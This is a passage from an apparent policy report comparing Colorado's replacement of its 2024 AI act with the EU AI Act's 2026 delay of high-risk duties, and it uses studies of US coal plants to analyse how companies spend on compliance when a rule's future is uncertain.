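| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the tool and data on request | Usable, with a new deadline |
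| Human review | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the software | Usable after retraining reviewers |
| Exemptions | Many deployers with under 50 employees could skip the programme and assessments | None for size; broad ones for health care, insurers and medical devices | Depends on the industry |

Legislators removed mainly requirements that companies examine their own software, and kept mainly requirements that companies tell people about it.

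Suppose a landlord turns down a tenant partly because of a score from a screening tool. The 2024 act would have required him to give her the principal reasons. The 2026 act instead requires him to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. If she asks, he must also identify the tool, the kinds of data it used, and the sources of that data. These disclosures might not tell her what lowered her score.

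The change to human review is more mixed. A company can now refuse a review because it would cost too much, which the 2024 act did not clearly allow. But the new act defines a review more strictly. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, such as the application itself, and may not simply default to the software's output.

One part of the 2026 act may help people who have suffered discrimination. When someone sues under Colorado's older discrimination laws over a decision that software influenced, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The act also voids contract clauses that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of the software to the other company. Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

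The new act covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. Small employers lose their old exemption, but it mainly spared them the programme and the assessments, which nobody has to carry out now.

Some of the changes remove duplicate paperwork. A bank that refuses a loan must already send the applicant a notice under federal credit law, and that notice can now satisfy the Colorado act too if it contains what the act requires. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records.

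The amount a company lost by preparing for the 2024 act depends on where else it operates. The act used two published frameworks as the benchmark for risk programmes, from the US standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, and companies also use these frameworks for other purposes. An employer with staff in California can adapt parts of a Colorado assessment for the risk assessments that California's privacy regulations require. A company that operates only in Colorado and hired consultants to write its programme probably lost most of the money it paid them.

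### What companies spent while they waited

Nobody appears to have published data on what companies spent preparing for the 2024 act or which projects they postponed because of it. In June 2026 the Colorado Attorney General (2026) invited the public to submit cost concerns and any related research before drafting rules for the new act. In October Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state had still not provided any quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses. The complaint is fair, but the Chamber represents more than three million businesses and could survey its members about what they spent on the 2024 act.

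Most of what lawyers and consultants wrote about the two acts is advice. In May 2026, for example, Tech Jacks Solutions recommended that companies build to the statute's minimum requirements and plan an update for when the rules came out. Such advice can show what careful companies were told, but it isn't evidence of what they did. The lawyers and consultants who give it also earn money when clients treat a new law as urgent.

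Without data on what companies did, the best guide is what they had reason to do. The duties that industry most wanted changed, such as the risk programme and the impact assessments, were also among the most expensive. A company that expected Polis to get his way would have put those off and started with cheap work it would need in any case, such as listing its tools and drafting notices. That would have been the right decision, and companies that waited gained again when the February date moved, when enforcement stopped in April and when the replacement passed in May. There is no estimate of that gain for Colorado like the one for US coal plants.

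If someone counts the companies that are ready on 1 January 2027, the number would be some evidence of whether companies still believed the state would keep to its deadlines.

### Correction or retreat

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new act as a correction that moves attention from the technology to its effects on people. The bills' sponsorship partly supports this view. Rodriguez sponsored both, and Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, who led the 2024 bill in the House, also put their names to the replacement. They may have thought it was better, or just the most they could save.

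The description is only partly right. Most of the new act's consumer duties begin when somebody gets a bad outcome, but companies are no longer required to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The new act drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the assessments, which the law firm Davis Polk counts among the most controversial parts of the old act.

On the opposite reading, lobbying and litigation deprived Coloradans of protection. They lost 11 months of coverage rather than two years, because the 2024 act was not due to apply until February 2026. The larger loss is permanent, because the duty to prevent discrimination will not return when the replacement takes effect in January 2027.

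The number of people that duty would have protected is uncertain, but the 2024 act would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their systems had probably caused discrimination. A year of those reports would have given legislators some evidence of how often biased software harms people, but they wrote the second act without it.

The new act will produce much less information. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so it guarantees only two reports.

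The lawsuit probably mattered less than its timing suggests, because the working group had proposed its replacement, under the same title as the final bill, before xAI sued. The suit may have changed the bargaining, though. Until late April, supporters of the 2024 act knew that it would apply on 30 June if the talks failed. Once enforcement stopped, they had less to gain by refusing a compromise.

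Advocates have since turned their attention to the new rules. EPIC, a privacy group, said in October that the draft was a positive step, but its lawyer testified that many of the provisions would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

Both readings are partly right because they are about different clauses. Letting one notice satisfy two laws was worth doing before anyone had built a separate system for each, but it did not require dropping the duty of care. Legislators could have made that change alone and waited to decide whether to drop the duty until they had some experience of how it worked.

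### Federal efforts to override state laws

Colorado's act also faced opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters of the ban tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. In the order, Trump criticized Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results.

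An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; only Congress or a court can set one aside. In late November 2026, Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions were both still on schedule. So far, federal pressure has had its effect mainly through the xAI case, where the Justice Department's support made the challenge more serious for the state.

This kind of pressure creates regulatory uncertainty even if no state changes its law. Normally a company can predict its obligations for next year by reading the statute and watching the state legislature. Now it also has to guess what a federal judge will decide and whether Congress will act. The state cannot settle either question, even by postponing the law or promising not to amend it.

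A federal override could also remove duties in many states at once. Building one compliance system for Colorado and California is usually sensible, but an override could end the need for it in both states on the same day. But if a company stops preparing because it expects a court to block a law, and the court upholds it, the company may have weeks to do a year's work.

Colorado's replacement act drops the ban that the order criticised, which probably makes the new act harder to attack. It is still vulnerable, because the order also objects to state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the 2026 act consists largely of compulsory disclosures. Colorado legislators passed a chatbot law the same month, and its provisions covering children are better protected, at least from the kind of bill the order proposes.

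### Rules due on the day the duties start

The 2026 act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day companies must start complying. Legislators gave the office $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. The office chose to write rules for the chatbot law in the same proceeding, although that law did not require any.

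The Colorado Attorney General's office moved quickly, taking informal comments until 13 July and filing a draft on 11 August. The schedule on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page set a deadline of 23 September for a revised draft, which came out on 6 October. The office held the public hearing on 26 October, leaving about nine weeks to settle the objections, publish the final text and let companies read it.

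Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, wrote that the August draft went "well beyond the statute" and offered the public a choice between two tests for which tools the act covers. The choice would determine whether some of the most common recruiting software is included. In August, a company could not yet find out whether it had any duties under the act.

The October draft settled on one test and kept a presumption that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output about a person and the decision matched that output. The company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

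Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation. A good reviewer and a good tool will often agree, so the rule would catch careful companies as well as careless ones. That worry is reasonable, but only the company knows how its manager reached the decision. Without some presumption, an employer could say that its manager happened to agree with every score, and a rejected applicant would have no way to rebut this.

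Two of Crenshaw's other complaints are weaker than they look:

- The draft requires companies to name the sources of the data they used, such as a particular data broker. Crenshaw argued that the word "categories" in the statute would be pointless if companies had to name every source. But the statute lists "types, categories, and sources", and the word "sources" would be just as pointless if categories were enough.
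- He wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to overrule the decision. It also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, to understand the tool's limits and not to default to its output.

His argument about speed is stronger. The draft would give a company 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that the company lacks, which could be very difficult for a company with many vendors.

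Colorado also has a general privacy law that covers some of the same decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum asked the attorney general to align the two laws' definitions and consumer rights (*FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*). If the final rules do not align them, companies will have to classify the same tool twice, as California employers must.

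Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. Weiser's office kept the January date and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

Until 2030, the statute gives a company 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general thinks can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period makes a year's delay harder to justify, though a company still has to spend money on a process that the final rules might change.

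The act takes effect in January whether or not the attorney general has finished the rules. Davis Polk wrote that the date depends on the rules being finished, but the statute contains no such condition. If the rules are late, companies will have to follow the statute alone and adjust when the rules arrive.

The xAI case could still delay the new act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the case was continuing in October. Because the new act replaces the 2024 act on 1 January, xAI will presumably have to challenge the new duties to keep its case going.

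The promise of gentle enforcement may not last long either. Crenshaw pointed out that a policy statement does not bind later decisions. Weiser has reached Colorado's two-term limit, and his successor takes office in January, within two weeks of when the act starts to apply.

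## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

Unlike Colorado, which cut back what its AI law required of companies, the European Union kept most of its AI Act's requirements and changed when they apply. The amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It also loosened a few duties and created a new ban.

### The timetable before and after

The Act regulates AI according to its risk. It bans a few practices, puts extensive duties on high-risk systems, and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. It puts no duties on most AI. Legislators staggered the start dates to give companies and governments longer to prepare for the harder parts. The table compares the original dates with the current ones, most of which come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

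| Duty or power | Original date | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Companies must make sure their staff understand AI | 2 February 2025 | Still applies, in a weaker form |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission can fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No change |
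| Hidden marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The sensitive areas include hiring, education and lending. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring, and, for regulated products, AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must check the quality of its data, document how it works, make sure people can oversee it, and meet requirements for accuracy and security. The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the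 system meets these requirements.

### Why the high-risk duties were not ready

The Act leaves the detail of these requirements to harmonised standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025. In June 2025, ten months after the Act entered into force, the Commission updated its request to match the final text and set a new deadline of 31 August, which the bodies also missed.

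In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their procedure for developing standards. If national members support a draft when it goes out for comment, there will be no formal vote, and any comments will go into the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as "an exceptional and temporary measure". Work on the next version starts as soon as the first is published, so companies that build to the first will probably have to adjust their systems again.

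The first standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply only after the European Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission published the reference on 19 October, 14 weeks after adoption, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported that month that the other standards were still in development.

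The standards work has also been criticized for secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to see that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern was reasonable, because these standards will largely determine how strict the Act is in practice. But more openness could slow the work further.

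The Commission also missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance, with examples, on which systems count as high-risk.

National governments were the third cause. Each had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority investigates systems on sale and can impose penalties. A notifying authority approves the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments where the Act requires an independent check. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland met the deadline by naming about 15 authorities, and that its government said it was among the few fully ready. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries. An April version of the list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, showed three of those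 eight choices still awaiting final adoption and had no entry for France, Germany or Poland.

The contact list measures only part of a country's readiness. According to a count of the authorities themselves by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, nine countries had named both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026, 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither. This count is unofficial, but it is broader than the Commission's and closer to the August deadline. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August. In some countries, this may have meant very little enforcement.

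### From "no stop the clock" to a delay

Companies were asking for a delay before the standards bodies missed their second deadline. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". It would have covered both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to apply a month later. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called in June for a pause. The Commission refused the day after the letter, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause or grace period.

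The Commission kept its word on general-purpose models, and those duties applied on time, but it changed its position on high-risk systems within five months. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposed amendment on 19 November, gave the late standards and missing authorities as the main reasons. Neither was a complete surprise, since the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline when Regnier spoke. Refusing a delay in July kept some pressure on the standards bodies and on governments, which may have been the aim. But the Commission was also telling companies to spend money preparing for a date it had reason to doubt.

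The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission confirmed that enough was available, companies would have had six months to comply in the sensitive areas and a year for products. If support never arrived, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for products. People would have benefited if the standards came early, but companies would have learned their deadline only months ahead, and from the Commission, which was also trying to get the standards finished. Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the two fallback dates as fixed deadlines.

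EU lawmakers nearly ran out of time to amend the Act. Parliament voted for its own changes on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Its negotiators hoped to agree with national governments by the end of April, but Mondaq reported that they could not settle which regulated products the Act should cover in full. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

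For eight months, companies faced a binding deadline that a pending proposal would remove. A company that stopped preparing in November would have been breaking the law on 2 August if the talks had taken another two weeks, so careful companies had to keep preparing for a deadline that probably would not take effect.

### What the amendment added and changed

Legislators added the ban on nudification apps during the negotiations; it was not in the Commission's November proposal. Their main reason was probably that, in the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had prompted its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children.

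Under the ban, a provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that predictably and repeatedly makes them if it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union says these safeguards could include filtering outputs, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of misuse. A user breaks the ban only by using an AI system to make such material. For adults, the ban covers realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, so it leaves out cartoons. It also does not stop doctors from using AI images in diagnosis and treatment.

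This ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to say whether it works. Providers had just over four months' notice, and no harmonised standard specifies which safeguards are adequate.

Most of the other changes reduce the work that companies or national governments have to do:

- Staff training. Companies had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support it, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
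- Overlap with product law. Makers of machinery no longer have to follow the Act's full high-risk rules. The Commission must put equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028, and by August 2027 it must decide which of the Act's duties it can limit for other products whose own safety laws already give the same protection.
- Supervision. The AI Office takes over from national authorities for many systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms. Slovenia's communications regulator, in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the exceptions, which include AI used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions.

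Many governments had asked for the last change because they could not find or afford enough experts. It shifts the work to the AI Office. The European Commission estimated in its proposal that the office would have to supervise at least 230 more systems, along with up to 100 built into platforms, and would need 53 more staff.

The change to staff training is the only one of these based on experience with a duty that already applied. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies in the AI Pact, a scheme for companies that promise to follow parts of the Act early. Of those who answered the question, 54 percent said that uncertainty about the training duty had cost them extra money. Many had been training staff anyway. This was some evidence that the duty caused disruption, but it came from a few dozen companies with an interest in lighter rules, and nobody had measured whether the training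 made staff better at using AI safely.

### What the Commission expected to save

The staff paper estimated that its proposed changes to the Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The changes were part of a larger package on digital rules that could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025).

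More than half of the estimated AI savings were unrelated to the delay. The Commission assumed that 222,750 companies each spent an extra €1,000 a year because of the training duty, and that removing it would save them €223 million. Legislators then kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies will not get all of that saving.

The Commission estimated that the delay itself would save €68 million to €204 million a year. In its 2021 impact assessment, it had estimated that the high-risk duties and compliance checks would cost €200 million to €600 million a year if standards were available. It then asked AI Pact companies how much more they would have to spend without standards. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no figure. The Commission took the average increase to be 34 percent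 and applied it to the 2021 estimate.

That average is wrong, or at least odd. Taking the middle of each range, and 80 percent for the top group, gives:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

This sum counts the 40 percent who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Those who gave one expected an average increase of about 57 percent, which would raise the savings to between €113 million and €340 million a year. But the sample is very small. The survey had 44 replies, companies could choose which sections to fill in, and the percentages are consistent with either 15 or 30 respondents.

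Other choices raised the estimate. The 2021 figures were theoretical maximums, and the table of savings lists the amount as recurring every year, although a delay saves money only while it lasts. According to the paper itself, there are "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the Act, since most of it did not yet apply.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the Commission's calculation of savings from the whole package "overly simplistic" and one-sided. The AI table supports this criticism, since it has no entry for harm to people during the delay or for money companies had already spent preparing for the old date. It also leaves out companies' largest gain, which is being able to put off the basic cost of complying as well as the extra cost of complying without standards. The estimate suggests that the sums are modest for an economy the size of the EU's,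 whether it is too high or too low.

### How ready companies were

The Commission consulted companies several times in 2025. In its public consultation, 77.5 percent of companies developing AI said their main difficulty was the timetable for high-risk systems, because the standards, guidance and authorities were late. Among AI Pact companies, 75 percent complained of ambiguous requirements and lack of guidance, and 52.5 percent of delayed standards. The most common problem among small and medium-sized firms, named by 30 percent, was instead uncertainty about the Act's scope and which of its rules applied to them, while 18 percent mentioned access to standards or other tools.

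These answers describe difficulties, so they do not show how many companies would have been ready by August 2026. The limited preparation reported in *From Obligation to Specification* suggests that many would not have been. The answers from smaller firms also suggest that they needed more than extra time. A firm that does not know whether it has duties under the Act needs guidance on the Act's scope, and without it will still be uncertain in 2027.

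There is no good evidence on how much investment companies paused or lost. The July 2025 letter presented the Act as a threat to Europe's competitiveness, but the Commission's savings estimates include no cancelled projects. Even a documented pause would be hard to interpret. A company might hold back a product because standards are missing, because it dislikes the duties, or because it expects the rules to be delayed. Better standards would help only with the first of these reasons, and talk of a delay encourages companies to wait for one.

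### What the delay costs people

The 2026 amendment delays the Act's first requirements for makers of CV-sorting software by 16 months. Until then, job applicants in the EU still have some protection from data protection law, which restricts decisions made by software alone, and from discrimination law, which applies whether or not an employer uses AI. But neither requires makers to test their software before selling it, and the need for such testing was much of the reason for the Act's high-risk rules.

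Some of the protection will be lost for much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly, though it sets a separate deadline for those used by public authorities. The amendment kept this exemption and clarified that a company that has sold one unit before the duties start can go on selling the same type and model. For example, a company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale under the old date. Now it can sell that tool for years without complying.

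Software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption when their makers update them. But the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid any redesign large enough to end it, including one that would make the product fairer or safer. The Commission did not estimate how many systems would stay exempt.

The European Commission's staff paper accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be infeasible or extremely costly. It expected no change in safety because the requirements would stay the same, but a requirement cannot prevent injuries before it applies.

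Consumer groups, other nonprofits and some standards bodies warned the Commission in 2025 that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance. The delay is especially awkward for the AI Pact, whose members the Commission had invited to prepare early. It is unclear how much they lost, but White & Case wrote that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required", so most of what they built will still be useful in 2027. Companies are most likely to have wasted compliance spending on systems that the clarified definition of a safety component takes out of the high-risk category. Those that designed their own quality management procedures may also have to revise them to get the legal benefit of the new standard.

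### Could companies have complied without standards?

The best defence of the delay is that the duties would have worked badly in August 2026. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has the extra cost of proving that its own methods are good enough. Some providers also need an outside body to assess their systems. If EU governments had not approved enough of these bodies, companies could have had finished products that they were not allowed to sell. In a country with no market surveillance authority, honest companies would have paid to comply while nobody checked the others.

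This defence fits some systems better than others. The European Union notes that, in the sensitive areas, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently need assessment by outside bodies. Makers of software for hiring, lending and education assess their own systems, so a shortage of outside assessors would not have kept those systems off the market.

Legislators also postponed duties that hardly depend on technical standards. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it, and an employer must tell its workers before using one on them. Legislators could have applied these duties in August 2026 and delayed only providers' technical duties, although they would first have had to settle, without the Commission's guidance, which systems counted as high-risk.

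Elsewhere the EU does apply duties without harmonised standards, as with the ban on nudification apps and the rules for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those models. Their makers rely on a code of practice, which is practical but does not bring the same legal presumption as harmonised standards. A similar code for hiring software might have worked, but it would have been harder to run. The AI Office can talk to each of the few companies that make the leading models, whereas the Commission roughly estimates that up to about 7,400 companies provide high-risk systems, most of them under national supervision.

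The Act also let the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies failed to deliver. The Commission could have started on these in September 2025. They would have taken time too and might have led to two competing sets of rules, but the Commission would have relied less on bodies that had already missed two deadlines.

A short delay for products and biometric systems was therefore easy to justify. Delaying every duty on hiring, credit and education software by 16 months is much harder to justify, because some of those duties were ready to take effect and the people they protect gained nothing from the delay.

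### Whether December 2027 will hold

The new dates solve the original problem only if the remaining standards and guidance arrive in time, and the schedule is already tight. Companies that wanted a full year with the finished standards before December 2027 would have needed them by December 2026, but only one was finished in October 2026. That standard took 14 weeks from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the others take as long, a standard adopted in August 2027 would take legal effect in November, a few weeks before the duties begin. The amendment also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after selling them, which could leave companies three months to use it.

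The Commission may do better this time. The standards bodies have a shorter procedure, one finished standard to build on and a final text to work from. More countries will presumably have named their authorities by then. Removing the trigger also helped, because companies can now plan around a date that only new legislation can change.

However, the EU has just passed such an act at the last moment, and the reasons it gave in 2026 could apply again in 2027. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were already urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital rules in a Digital Fitness Check, and said it would propose any further changes in the second half of its term. That half starts in mid-2027, about when companies that have put off compliance work would have to begin it.

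## Compliance spending when a rule's future is uncertain: US coal plants

Companies preparing for Colorado's and the EU's AI laws had to decide how much to spend on duties that legislators might change, but few left a public record of their decisions. American power companies faced a similar choice while courts considered whether to strike down new air pollution rules. Federal databases record each coal plant's hourly emissions, when its owner installs pollution controls and when it closes, so economists can see what the owners did while they waited.

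### The value of waiting, with numbers

Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that firms have good reason to put off an investment they cannot undo if they will soon know more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* made this idea standard.

Suppose a company has a year before a new duty applies. Preparing now costs 100. If legislators replace the rule during the year, adapting the finished work costs another 60. If the company waits for the final version it has to rush, which costs 115 whatever the rule turns out to be. With *p* as the chance of replacement, the average cost of preparing now is

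100 + 60*p*

Waiting costs 115, and preparing now costs more than that on average when *p* is above 25 percent. If *p* is 10 percent, preparing now costs 106 on average, so the company should start. If *p* is 50 percent, preparing now costs 130 on average, so waiting saves 15.

The company may be right to wait, but the people the rule was meant to protect go a year without safeguards, and the company does not pay for the harm to them. If the safeguards would have prevented harm worth 30, the full cost of waiting is 145, and waiting is better overall only when the chance that the rule is replaced is above 75 percent. When that chance is between 25 and 75 percent, waiting is cheaper for the company but worse overall.

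*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026) calculates similar thresholds for real plants, modeling the carbon price at which an owner should close one. If the owner knows the carbon price won't change, a hard coal plant should close if that price is at least €41.90 a tonne. If the price may rise or fall, with the same average, the owner should wait until it reaches €46.90, about 12 percent higher, because the price might drop again and closing is permanent. The wider the possible price swings in the model, the longer the owner should wait.

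Uncertainty about policy can affect firms' investment more than uncertainty about markets. *Random carbon tax policy and investment into emission abatement technologies* (2024) describes an earlier model in which firms do best to postpone investing in cleaner equipment until the government announces its policy, while ordinary changes in market prices barely affect the decision.

### Plants waiting for a court, 2005 to 2008

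In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered power plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already needed a permit for each ton they emitted of sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and contributes to acid rain. From 2010, plants in the 28 states would need two permits per ton. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, argued in court that their pollution did too little harm to other states for the rule to include them. In December 2008 the court excused Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in. Until then, plant owners in the three states had gone more than three years without knowing whether they would have to comply.

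Dorsey's *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) compared 81 coal boilers in the three states with 880 in the rest of the area and 200 outside it. An owner who wanted to cut emissions could install a scrubber, a large machine that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, and one for a 500-megawatt plant would cost about $160 million at Dorsey's assumed price of $319 per kilowatt. The owner could also buy coal with less sulphur, which raises operating costs but is easy to stop buying.

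Owners in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than owners elsewhere in the area to install a scrubber by 2009. Many bought permits or cleaner coal instead, although the evidence on coal is weaker and is not statistically significant in Dorsey's strictest test. After the ruling, plants in Florida and Texas caught up, and in 2010 they were more likely than plants in the other covered states to add a scrubber. Plants in the three states also went back to higher-sulphur coal. None of the nine Minnesota boilers without a scrubber got one in the next two years.

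The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants less likely to face the rule cut their pollution by 13 percent less on average, and that the uncertainty added $124 million to compliance costs. The working paper had put the cost at $252 million, which shows how much such figures depend on the method. In the working paper, plants in Florida and Texas spent $333 million on permits that they could have avoided by installing scrubbers sooner, while plants in Minnesota, facing the same uncertainty, saved $81 million by not buying scrubbers they turned out not to need.

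Owners in the three states might simply have disliked pollution controls. Dorsey tested this in two ways and found evidence against it. Plants there had responded to an earlier acid rain programme much as plants elsewhere did, and the difference persisted among companies that owned plants both in the three states and outside them. A harder problem is that the lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply as well as making its future less certain. Owners would have spent less on a rule they thought unlikely to apply even if they had no hope of learning more by waiting, so the 13 percent doesn't measure the value of waiting alone.

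Owners whose prices were set by a state regulator reacted much less to uncertainty about the rule, probably because the regulator could let them recover the cost of a scrubber from their customers. Plants that sold power on the open market had no such protection, and most AI companies don't either.

### What owners believed about the mercury rule

The EPA's next big rule for coal plants was the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards of 2012, which limited mercury, arsenic and other pollutants that cause cancer and birth defects. Owners had to comply by 2015, though the EPA widely granted extensions to 2016. Owners had reason to doubt the rule would survive, because a court had thrown out the EPA's previous mercury rule in 2008 and several states soon challenged the new one. The Supreme Court agreed in 2014 to hear the case, and in 2015 it told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force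 in the meantime.

Because owners' beliefs about the case were never recorded, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2024) inferred them from the owners' actions in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*. They studied 310 generators, the individual units that make up a power plant, in the eastern United States from 2006 to 2017. All belonged to independent companies that sold electricity on the open market.

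The federal rule was the main threat for 217 of these generators. The other 93 were in states that already had their own mercury rules. State legislatures had written some of those rules, and agencies had drafted others with the big plant owners, so hardly anyone challenged them in court. The researchers assumed that owners in those states were sure the rules would apply, so their behaviour showed what owners do when they are certain of a mercury rule.

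Each year an owner could fit controls, close the generator, or keep running it without controls in the hope that the rule would not be enforced. The researchers calculated each generator's yearly profit from hourly electricity prices and fuel costs. They then estimated how likely owners thought enforcement was, along with the costs of fitting controls and of closing, by finding the values that best explained owners' choices. If owners under the federal rule put off both controls and closure more than similar owners under state rules, the estimated likelihood is lower.

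The table shows the raw counts for generators under the federal rule and the estimated belief that the EPA would be able to enforce it in 2016.

| Year | Fitted controls | Closed | Estimated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | 23 | 100% |
| 2013 | 1 | 18 | 74% |
| 2014 | 2 | 7 | 43% |
| 2015 | 9 | 21 | 100% |

Owners acted when the rule was new and again when its deadline was close, but did little in 2014, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Their retirement announcements also fit this pattern. At the start of 2012, owners newly reported plans to retire 8.6 percent of generators under the federal rule by 2015, compared with 1.4 percent of those in states with their own rules.

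The individual percentages are rough. The 43 percent for 2014 has a standard error of 18 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 to nearly 80 percent. When the researchers assumed that state and federal controls cost the same, the estimates for 2013 and 2014 fell to 62 and 30 percent. They also advise caution about 2012, because owners in the comparison states may also have had doubts in the year a rule was announced. Most state rules came earlier, when natural gas was more expensive and coal plants earned more, so the model has to correct for that. The dip in 2013 and 2014, which matters most, still appears after these changes.

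### Why early certainty would have meant more pollution

Gowrisankaran and colleagues then ran two simulations of the years after 2012. In both, the rule had a 79 percent chance of applying in 2016, the average of the four estimates. The only difference was that nobody learned the outcome until 2016 in one simulation, while everybody learned it in 2012 in the other.

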